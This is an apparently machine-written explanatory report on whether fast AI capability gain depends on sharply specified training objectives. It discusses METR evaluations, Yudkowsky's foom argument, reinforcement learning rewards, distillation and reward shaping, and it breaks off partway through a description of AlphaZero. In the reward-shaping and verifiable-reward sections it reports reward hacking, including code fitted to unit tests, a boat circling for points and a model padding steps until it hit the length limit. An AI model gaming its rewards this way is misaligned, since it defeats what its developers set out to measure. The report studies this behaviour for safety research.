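# Does Rapid Capability Gain Require Sharply Specified Objectives?

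## What counts as a sharply specified objective

AI systems acquire most of their abilities through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to raise or lower a quantity called the training objective. For a chess program, this may be the share of games won. For a language model, it is usually how well the model predicts the next piece of a text. An objective is sharply specified if a definite rule determines how good any attempt is. Checkmate provides such a rule, but an objective like "write a moving story" leaves open how to judge an attempt. The question is whether an AI system can improve quickly and across many fields only when its objective is as exact as checkmate, or whether looser objectives, or objectives that name no task at all, can produce the same improvement.

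If rapid capability gain requires sharply specified objectives, and so stays within mathematics, code and games, it will still be disruptive, but people will keep the parts of research, management and politics where nobody can write down the correct answers. If it doesn't require them, that division of labour will not last, and forecasters who expect a sudden rise in general ability will have one fewer objection to answer.

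In recent measurements, models seem to do better on tasks with exact objectives. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also completed, and rates each task by how long it took them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026),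 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In a trial they ran, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

METR also studied how fast the AI company Anthropic is improving its models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate is about twice the company's earlier pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it.

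These findings do not show that exact objectives cause rapid capability gain. An answer key makes a task easier to train on, but it also makes progress easier to see, and laboratories spend more on such tasks for both reasons. A model could become much better at judging philosophical arguments before any benchmark showed the improvement. Poor performance on open-ended work also does not show that progress is slow, since a model may be bad at choosing research directions and still be improving quickly.

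### The thesis of rapid capability gain

Rapid capability gain is a large rise in what an AI system can do within a short time, such as months, days or hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made it one of the main claims in his case for worrying about AI. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reprinted an early version of that case and answered it point by point. In it, Yudkowsky wrote of "the possibility of AIs gaining in capability very rapidly", or of their reaching large absolute differences in capability, or both. Caplan replied that a possibility exists in every scenario, and wished for a probability with a time frame. Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still continuing two years after an AI passed a Turing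 test in which the examiner could probe any human ability that fits into an hour's conversation.

In an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Yudkowsky discussed how quickly artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system whose abilities range as widely as a person's, might gain power. He assigned "a bunch of probability, maybe not certainty" to this happening in a year or less. If the growth took 20 years, he said, his scenario would not happen.

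Yudkowsky's example was AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned Go and chess by self-play (playing against copies of itself). By his account, AlphaZero took less than a day to surpass everything humans had learned about Go. It saw no human games and contained no code specific to Go. He had already drawn the same lesson from an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength after three days of self-play. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) continued his old argument with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to advance through accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies. ("Foom" is slang for a runaway rise in AI ability.) In that debate, Yudkowsky had mostly discussed AI systems that improve themselves. He now argued that Go showed rapid progress does not require self-improvement, because within two years programs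 had gone from never threatening a professional to playing far above any human.

The three days are the length of one training run, while the two years include the time researchers spent redesigning the program between runs. The objective stayed the same throughout, as it had for decades before, because the rules of Go determine who wins. Programs played badly under that objective until methods and hardware improved, so an exact objective is not sufficient for rapid gain. It is harder to say whether one is necessary, and Go cannot settle the question because every Go program had an exact objective.

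Yudkowsky conceded that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play" and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. Hanson's reply, as Yudkowsky recounts it to Harris, is that such systems are still narrow and that things will change once they become general. A more specific version of that reply concerns objectives. Yudkowsky's thesis is about speed, and neither wording of it mentions a training objective, but his favourite example, AlphaZero, has about as exact an objective as exists. If AlphaZero's speed came from that exactness, the example gives little reason to expect the same speed in diplomacy or biology.

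He also argues that human brains grew because each increase in size brought more reproductive advantage than the one before, which suggests that intelligence does not get steadily harder to increase. Natural selection has no stated target, so this argument does not depend on anything like a rule for winning. But it is weaker support for rapid gains, since brains took millions of years to grow.

### How training turns feedback into ability

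A large language model begins with pretraining, in which it works through an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training objective is a loss, or measure of error, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss. *RLP* (2025) notes that next-token prediction is the standard pretraining objective and that it gives models a grasp of grammar and meaning that "transfers broadly", which means that it improves performance on tasks outside the training.

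Reinforcement learning works from a score for what the model does, with no text to imitate. *Poly-EPO* (2026) sets out the textbook version. At each step the learner is in some state s, such as a position on a chessboard, and takes an action a, such as a move. A reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to that step, and the learner passes to a new state. The policy, written π(a | s), is the learner's way of acting: the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

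E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One complete attempt, from the start to the final result, is an episode.

*Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) applies this scheme to a language model. The state is the prompt and the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. The episode ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. The policy is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, which pretraining produces and reinforcement learning then adjusts.

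In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check determines the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a suite of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones.

Such a check gives one number at the end of an episode that may contain thousands of tokens. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a common way of learning from it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid division by zero), and applies the resulting value to every token of that attempt. Suppose two attempts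 in eight succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every token in a successful attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and every token in a failed one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every value is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) combined the stages in a small-scale study of chess. Its models, the largest with a billion parameters, first learned from human games on the website Lichess and then practised on puzzles by reinforcement learning. An attempt at a puzzle scored 1 if every move matched the known solution and 0 otherwise, so three right moves followed by a wrong one scored the same as no right moves at all.

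### Three meanings of "objective"

Suppose a company trains a model on programming problems with verifiable rewards, and a customer then asks the model to tidy up a messy program. The training objective was to pass unit tests. The customer's task is to make the program tidy, but nobody has defined tidiness. The model may also have goals of its own, meaning outcomes it tends to bring about across many situations. These might be working code or passed tests by whatever means, or the outcomes might be too inconsistent to call goals. Engineers can read the training objective in their own code and the task in the prompt, but they have to infer the model's own goals from its behaviour or its inner workings.

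Each of these can be sharp while the others are vague. Next-token prediction is an exact training objective, but people mostly ask the resulting models to do things that have no exact standard. Conversely, a model trained on people's ratings of essays may be asked to do a sum, which has one right answer. AlphaZero is a confusing example to reason from because winning is both its training objective and its task.

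Yudkowsky's 2016 list shows how easily the meanings can be confused. It opens with the claim that intelligence can serve any "compact goal", then discusses the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make more paperclips. Those are goals of a finished system, whereas AlphaZero's rule for winning is part of a training process. A reader who confuses the two may conclude, without the further premises needed, that an AI which improves fast must resemble a paperclip maximizer, or that an AI without such sharply specified goals cannot improve fast.

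### The properties that make up sharpness

An objective is sharp or loose with respect to a particular ability, and the same objective can be sharp for one ability and loose for another. Every training objective is exact in one sense, because even a vague aim has to become a number before training can use it. If that were enough to make an objective sharp, the answer to this report's question would be trivially yes. Sharpness depends instead on how the number relates to the ability that people want. Suppose a second model reads stories and gives each a mark out of ten. The mark is a judged reward, which is a reward from a person or a model that assesses quality where no automatic check exists. It is a definite number, but no definite rule connects it with good stories, so the objective is loose for the ability to write them.

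A sharply specified objective must be definite, but a machine can't always apply a definite rule. For example, any given program either eventually stops or runs forever, yet mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general procedure can determine which for all programs. A machine can also apply a check that is a poor guide to what people care about. *RLP* reports that some researchers reward a model for its own confidence, which a computer can calculate exactly but which can be high when the answer is wrong.

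How sharp an objective is and how often it gives feedback are separate properties, though people often confuse them. A sparse reward comes rarely, often only at the end of an episode, while a dense reward comes at every step or nearly every step. The chess puzzles have a sparse reward that is perfectly sharp. Every attempt gets a definite score, although the score doesn't show which move was wrong. An editor who marks up every sentence of a draft gives dense feedback that isn't sharp, because no definite rule determines the marks.

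Noise is a separate defect from vagueness. The rules of poker determine who wins each hand, but a bad player with good cards often wins, so a single hand is weak evidence of skill. Over thousands of hands, the luck averages out. Averaging helps less when the objective is vague. If a thousand readers grade a story, their average grade will be stable, but it measures average taste, which may differ from what anyone meant by a good story.

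An objective can also be partial, covering only some of what matters. *Soft-SVeRL* observes that exact reference answers may be "unavailable or insufficient", and the insufficient ones are partial in this sense. The same paper calls verifiable rewards reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the policy. That description fits an answer key in arithmetic but is too strong for unit tests, which try a program on only some inputs. A model that writes code to fit only the tested inputs is reward hacking, meaning that it scores well on the training objective without doing what the designers wanted to measure.

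Objectives also differ in whether they stay fixed. The rule for winning at chess never changes, although in self-play the opponent gets stronger, so play that won last week may lose today. With curiosity, the score for the same event can change. Curiosity is an intrinsic reward, meaning that it is calculated from the learner's own predictions, knowledge or outputs, with no outside task. In a common version, the reward is the learner's error in predicting what happens next, so an event earns less reward as it becomes familiar.

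| Objective | Definite rule? | Automatic check? | How often? | Clean or noisy? | Complete or partial? | Fixed or changing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at chess | Yes | Yes | Once a game | Clean | Complete for winning | Fixed rule, changing opponents |
| Next-token prediction | Yes | Yes | Every token | Noisy: many words would fit, the text has one | Complete for prediction, partial for other skills | Fixed |
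| "Write a good story" | No | No | Usually once a story | Noisy: readers disagree | Any stated test is partial | Changes with taste |
| Curiosity | Yes | Yes | Every step | Noisy: random events can score highly | Names no task | Changes as the learner learns |
| Natural selection | Nobody sets one | No; organisms leave offspring or do not | Over a lifetime | Very noisy: luck kills fit organisms | Names no task | Changes with the environment |

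Language models pretrain on next-token prediction, which is among the most exact objectives in use, so it is hard to cite them as proof that vague objectives are enough. But this training also produced skill at many things the objective does not measure, and anyone who cites the models as proof that exactness is necessary has to explain how.

### The argument for "yes"

The case that rapid capability gain requires sharply specified objectives, and that systems with vague goals will therefore stay weak, needs four premises:

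1. Fast improvement needs feedback that is rich in information about which attempts are better.
2. Only a sharply specified objective gives such feedback.
3. Ability gained under one sharp objective does not spread far beyond it.
4. A highly capable system must have definite goals of its own.

The arithmetic of GRPO supports premise 1, since the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores. It also shows that feedback can be sharp without being rich. The study of chess puzzles left its hardest band out of the overall results because its models rarely solved those puzzles, and when every attempt fails, even a perfectly sharp reward carries no information about which attempt was better. Premise 2 requires that loose objectives never supply rich feedback, and this looks vulnerable where people make comparisons. Readers who could not state a rule for good stories may still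 agree on which of two drafts is better, and premise 1 requires no more than that.

Together, premises 1 and 2 imply that fast improvement needs a sharp objective somewhere in training, but not that every ability needs its own. A model might practise on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and become better at legal argument as a result. Premise 3 rules out this kind of transfer. If it is true, progress across many fields can go no faster than people or machines can write exact objectives for each of them. Premise 3 would explain the gap that METR and Kapoor et al. report between checkable and open-ended work, but so would skill that transfers only partly or with a delay.

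Premises 1 to 3 concern training and leave open what the finished system will pursue, so the conclusion that an AI with vague goals must remain weak also requires premise 4. Someone could accept the first three premises and still believe that training on a precise objective produces highly capable systems with no settled goals. It is also possible to reject all three and expect training on a loose objective to produce a system with goals as definite as a paperclip maximizer's.

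## Rare and frequent feedback

Premise 1 is that fast improvement needs feedback rich in information about which attempts are better. The obvious way to enrich feedback is to give it more often. Suppose a task consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, each with one right answer, and a learner begins by guessing. If it earns a reward only when all 20 choices are right, a random attempt succeeds about once in a million tries (1 in 2²⁰). If it finds out after each choice whether that choice was right, a wrong guess reveals the right answer, so it needs at most two guesses per choice and 40 for the whole task. The rule for a right answer is equally exact in both cases.

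The gap can shrink even if feedback comes only at the end. A learner that already makes each choice correctly 90% of the time gets all 20 right, and earns the reward, about once in eight tries (0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%). The final score could also be the number of correct choices. Then even a learner that starts out knowing nothing could change one choice at a time, see whether the score rose or fell, and know every answer after 21 attempts. It took a million tries because the scoring was all-or-nothing and the learner knew nothing at the start.

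Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a general result of this kind for records that show only the total reward for each attempt. A learner can find step-by-step rewards whose sums best fit those totals, then proceed as if it had observed them. It needs more data than a learner that did observe a reward at every step, but the extra amount grows only as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially.

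The result depends on the record covering the situations that a good policy would reach. Jia and colleagues measure coverage by taking how often the good policy reaches a situation and takes a certain action, and dividing it by how often that situation and action appear together in the record. In the 20-choice task with all-or-nothing scoring, random attempts reach the end with a perfect run once in a million tries, so the ratio is about a million and the guarantee is useless. If the final score counts right choices, the ratio is two.

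Step-by-step marks still help in experiments. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared models trained to grade mathematical solutions, some on marks for each step and others on a verdict on the whole solution. Each grader then tried to pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem, and the graders trained on step marks did better at every amount of training data. Checking only the final answer accepts solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning. But step marks also beat whole-solution verdicts from a large grading model, which are less prone to that error.

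*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a ratio for a similar problem, learning to check a chain of n reasoning steps. Marking each step reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of roughly n / ln n, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. These factors are far smaller than the gap between a million and 40 because the learner is given finished chains and only has to find where they go wrong, without first having to reach a success by chance.

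### Bits per episode

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a learner can get from a reward. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and the learner finds out only whether it succeeded, the average information per episode is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Chance of success, p | Bits per episode, H(p) | Episodes per bit | Groups of eight with identical scores |
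|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 12 | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 88 | 99% |

The last column shows how often GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem, would learn nothing from a group of eight attempts. The formula also explains the million tries in the 20-choice task, because the right sequence takes 20 bits to specify and a random all-or-nothing attempt yields about 0.00002 bits.

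Pretraining, by contrast, supplies the most information when the model's predictions are worst, which is when a success-or-failure reward supplies the least. The model sees the right token every time and receives −log₂ q bits of information, where q is the probability it had given that token. If q was one in 100,000, the token carries 16.6 bits. A reinforcement learner guessing at the same token would fail 99,999 times in 100,000, and each failure would rule out only one candidate.

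This mismatch may persist through most of the learning curve. Suppose each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing, as the scaling laws for pretraining suggest. The climb from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 then takes four stages with similar amounts of computing, and even at the end of the fourth, a reward carries less than half a bit of information.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the university's philosopher Toby Ord also accounts for the compute needed to produce each attempt. He estimates that pretraining provides at most 16 bits of information per token at the start and about 3 once it is well under way. As a rough check, he divides the capacity of OpenAI's GPT-4 (about 3 × 10¹³ bits) by its roughly 10¹³ tokens of training text, which also gives 3.

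In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a reward, so it receives less than one ten-thousandth of a bit per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, which means less than a millionth of a bit per token. The information per token keeps falling as tasks get longer. A model that practised on month-long projects, and was told only at the end whether it had succeeded, would get at most one bit per project.

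Ord notes that his figures are upper limits and that a model may learn less than they allow. A reward that gives credit for partial success can carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few. Information about whether an attempt succeeded is also more useful than much other information, because it nearly always matters to the task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly ever does. His best guess at why reinforcement learning has succeeded anyway is that the shortage of bits reduces models' breadth but not their depth.

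Sometimes a model has almost no successes to learn from during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from public software projects. The engineers fixed the faults that had made earlier runs collapse, and training became stable, but the model still didn't learn to fix any new bugs. When they stopped the run at step 146, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the average reward was 0.18, slightly lower than at step 16. Each attempt took about ten rounds of commands, and the final reward didn't show which ones had mattered. Sparse reward was probably not the only cause, since the training set had only about 280 bugs.

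### A teacher that grades every token

A learner can get feedback on every token if a model that already has the skill grades its work. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method that does this in four steps:

1. Engineers choose a teacher, a model that performs well on the task, and keep it fixed.
2. The student, usually a smaller model, writes its own attempts, and the program records the probability it gave each token.
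3. The teacher reads those attempts and computes the probability it would have given each of the same tokens.
4. Each token gets the reward log π_teacher − log π_student, and a reinforcement learning update adjusts the student.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the reward is ln(0.01/0.5), or −3.9. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero. "On-policy" means the student is trained on text it generated itself. In ordinary distillation it is trained on the teacher's text, so it gets no practice at recovering from mistakes the teacher never makes.

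Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, illustrates the grading with a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student model treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher model gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. Grading against an answer key would have scored only the final answer.

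The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0% on AIME'24, the 2024 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one training processor). On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took about 1,800.

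The Qwen team also counted how many problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Distillation increased that number, but reinforcement learning did not. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, while learning from the teacher enabled it to solve new ones. The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab ran an experiment that separates finding a skill from copying it. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The teacher had needed 70 updates to reach its final level, and the student reached the same level in fewer than 10, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. Both began as the same model, so the teacher's size can't explain the difference. The researchers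 think reinforcement learning consists mostly of searching for strategies that work, and that a student copying the final strategy skips this search.

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, asked where in training a limited stock of problems with checkable answers is most useful. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student directly on the problems with GRPO, it scored 75.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. When they used the same problems to train an 8-billion-parameter teacher first, and then distilled the teacher into the student, the student scored 79.3%. Distilling the same teacher without first training it on the problems gave only 71.5%, worse than training the student directly.

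So the dense signal hurt when the teacher had not first learned from a sparse one. With Llama models, too, even an untrained teacher almost nine times the student's size gave worse results than direct training (55.4% against 59.8%), while a trained one gave better results (62.1%). On programming problems, the trained teacher again gave the best results, but the untrained teacher and direct training were nearly level. Sang and colleagues held the number of problems fixed but not the amount of computing, so the comparison favours their method if computing is the scarcer resource. They tested only mathematics and code, with students of up to 8 billion parameters.

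The teacher and the student can be the same model. In *SRPO* (2026), the model reflects on its attempt, then learns to give each token the probability it would have given with the reflection in view. This removes the need for a stronger model, but it works only where reflection improves the model's judgment, so the model must already have the skill in some form.

The method also doesn't need an answer key. After Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on its internal documents, the model's score on a standard test of instruction following fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation on ordinary chat requests, with the original model as teacher, brought the score back to 83%. The training objective was exact, since it compared probabilities, but nobody had to write a rule for what makes a reply good. This counts against premise 2, which says that only a sharply specified objective can supply rich feedback.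 The counterexample is limited, because the distillation recovered a skill that the original model already had.

### Rewards along the way

Without a teacher, designers can still add rewards for signs of progress, which is called reward shaping, but a program may learn to collect these rewards without achieving the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly and timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

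Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already worked out which added rewards are safe. Their answer uses a potential, a function Φ that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount on later rewards. The theorem is that any policy which is best with the bonus is also best without it, and the reverse.

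To see why, add up the bonuses over an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on where the attempt started. (If the task ends, the potential must be zero at the end.) Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that if a bonus doesn't have this form, it changes the best policy in at least one task.

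Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example with a bicycle. Each move costs 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back costs 1, so a cyclist who goes forward and back forever, gaining 1 point each time, scores more than one who reaches the goal. If the designer instead bases the bonus on a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a move back costs 4. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it would without the bonus. Klassen also quotes a 1998 study that made the same mistake with a simulated bicycle, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around the starting point.

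*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains the boat's behavior in the same terms. The points for hitting targets acted as a shaping reward that was not based on a potential, so they changed the best policy from racing to circling. If the shaping reward had been based on a potential, a lap that ended where it began would have earned nothing extra.

The theorem ensures that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a badly chosen potential may not help the learner find that policy. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the total reward the best policy would collect from each state, which makes learning easy. A designer who knew these totals would already know how to do the task, just as distillation needs a teacher that can already do it.

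Language models can also exploit rewards for intermediate steps. In a 2026 Stanford course project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics using the same algorithm with three kinds of reward. The model initially scored 37.5% on held-out problems. It reached 52% with a reward for the final answer alone and 43% with token-by-token distillation. With a reward for each plausible-looking step, it reached 48% and then fell to zero. Because the algorithm added up the rewards for all remaining steps, the model earned more by writing more steps. It learned to write until it hit the length limit, and it stopped giving answers.

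The sparsest of the three rewards performed best here, but the comparison was short and put distillation at a disadvantage, because the teacher's solutions averaged 3,200 tokens and the student could write only 1,536.

Another way to deal with sparse rewards is to relabel failures. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, observed that when a robot arm pushes a box to the wrong place, the attempt still shows how to get a box to that place. Their program stores each failed attempt a second time, with the actual result recorded as the goal, and learns from that copy as a success. They tested this on a puzzle that involves turning one string of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time. A standard algorithm solved strings of up to 13 digits, and with relabelling it solved strings of up to 50.

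"Hindsight Experience Replay" reports that in robot experiments, relabelling failed attempts as successes at the goals they happened to reach worked better with a plain success-or-failure reward than with a shaped one. Relabelling lets a program learn more from rare feedback without a teacher or extra hints, but it needs exact rules for working out which goal any result would have satisfied. Another way to deal with rare feedback is curiosity, which rewards a learner for encountering things it can't yet predict.

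### Few bits aimed at the task

Reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a type of problem to solving it almost every time within a few hundred or a few thousand updates. Gains sometimes appear after ten updates, whereas ten updates of pretraining achieve almost nothing. If bits per token determined speed, we would expect reinforcement learning to be the slowest part of training.

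A hypothesis from July 2026 explains this by what the bits are about. Pretraining scores a model on every token, so most of its bits concern wording, style and facts that don't affect whether the model can, say, fix a bug. For bug fixing, those bits are noise and can obscure the few that matter. A success-or-failure reward carries at most one bit, but that bit is entirely about success. A few such bits can therefore improve the model at the task more than many bits about other things.

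The main argument for this view compares two ways of training a model on the same kind of text. Engineers can use reinforcement learning, or they can collect the model's own successful attempts and train it to predict them token by token. Prediction gives a much denser signal, so judging by the number of bits, it should easily outperform reinforcement learning. According to the hypothesis's proponent, it does worse. Since the data are the same, the difference must come from the objective. A model trained to predict a successful attempt has to learn all the attempt's accidental features along with the ones that made it succeed.

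In a parallel case from pretraining, the loss drops sharply within hundreds or thousands of updates when engineers reduce the learning rate late in a run. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and smaller updates let random errors average out, so the model can pick up finer detail. On this account, reinforcement learning also improves the ratio of signal to noise, but for one kind of task rather than for text in general.

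The hypothesis holds only if pretraining has already brought success within reach, as it had for the bug-fixing model in *What Broke & Why*. A few bits are enough only if the model needs a small change. Reinforcement learning could not teach a language from nothing, because that takes an enormous number of bits, and a model that never succeeds gets almost none.

If the hypothesis is right, it accounts for several other facts:

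- Programs that learned Atari games from scratch needed far more play than a person does, because reward had to teach them everything, including how to see.
- Making such programs larger brought less benefit than making language models larger, since there was too little information to fill the extra parameters.
- Laboratories now put a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which the model reads examples of the kind of work it will practise. This raises its success rate before the rewards begin.
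- Reinforcement learning improves the tasks it rewards much more than others, which would contribute to the uneven ability of current models.

Game-playing programs can learn from attempts by their earlier versions, whereas training a language model on slightly outdated attempts can make it collapse. One speculative explanation is that a program early in training benefits from any roughly correct signal, while a finely adjusted model is easily disrupted.

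*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a small change to a model can be enough to improve its performance substantially. The researchers froze a model with about 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 new numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning on school-level word problems raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions, with the same 13 numbers, raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

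Their explanation closely resembles the hypothesis. In reinforcement learning, only the features of an attempt that lead to success correlate with the reward, so over many fresh attempts the useful features add up and the rest cancel out. A worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to store all of it.

The ceiling on bits need not limit learning. The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and went through the set three times, for a total of 90,000 rewards and at most 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers can hold only 208 bits, so the rewards could supply enough information even if most of it was wasted.

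These results call for caution. Morris and colleagues note that the pretraining data for the model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, may have included similar problems, and Llama models needed larger changes to reach the same scores. On a harder mix of mathematics tests, training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model. Because the worked solutions came from a dataset rather than the model, the experiment doesn't show whether training on a model's own successes would do as badly.

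The distillation results favour feedback that is both dense and well aimed, so the dense signal's wide lead over the sparse one is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it first appears. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the teacher differed from the student only in its practice at mathematics, so nearly every difference in their probabilities was related to mathematics. The untrained teacher in the study by Sang and colleagues gave just as many marks per attempt, but they steered the student towards the habits of a larger model that had not practised the task, and the student ended up worse than with sparse rewards.

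Ord allows that bits differ in value, the rival hypothesis is consistent with his arithmetic, and both predict narrow gains from reinforcement learning. They differ on how much the arithmetic implies about the speed of improvement. The rival hypothesis is persuasive for tasks that a pretrained model can already do occasionally. It is a weaker answer to Ord's point about long tasks, because one bit of feedback a month is very little information, however well targeted. Fast improvement on such tasks would need partial credit, a capable teacher, or skill carried over from shorter tasks.

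A weaker form of Premise 1 therefore still holds. Fast improvement needs enough relevant information to close the gap between what a model can do and what the task requires. Frequent feedback is only one way to supply that information, and pretraining can narrow the gap instead. The hypothesis also supports the "yes" side less than its references to exact aim suggest. It assumes that the reward measures what people want, which the points in the boat race did not, but a reward can do that without being sharp. For example, a judge who picks the better of two essays 70% of the time supplies weak information, but all of it is about quality.

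Researchers could test the hypothesis by rewriting one set of successful attempts with more and more irrelevant variety in wording. Training that predicts the attempts token by token should then slow down, while reinforcement learning on the same problems should hardly change.

It would also help to know how close "within reach" has to be, since such a vague condition could be used to explain away any failure. One could take versions of a model from several points in pretraining, with success rates of perhaps 50%, 1% and 0.1%, and give them the same reward and number of attempts. H(p) predicts that the 1% model starts with about a twelfth as much information per attempt as the 50% model. If it still caught up quickly, the number of bits would be a poor predictor of how fast models improve, even for models that rarely succeed.

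## Self-play and exact rules for winning

A beginner rarely succeeds at an all-or-nothing task, so it learns almost nothing from the reward. Self-play avoids this problem because even a bad player beats a copy of itself about half the time, and the rules determine which copy won.

A game against a copy of itself can give a beginner nearly 90 times as much information as a game against a champion it beats once in a thousand tries, according to the formula for bits per episode and ignoring draws. The copy improves along with the learner, so the odds stay near even and each result stays informative, although there is still only one result per game. Researchers call the resulting series of ever-harder problems an automatic curriculum, or autocurriculum. Self-play is fast because a rule can score millions of games without a person and because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner.

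### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It began with random parameters and repeated four steps:

1. **Search.** A neural network looks at the position and gives a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Guided by these numbers, a search program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a second set of probabilities, π.
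2. **Play.** The program chooses moves for both sides according to π until the game ends.
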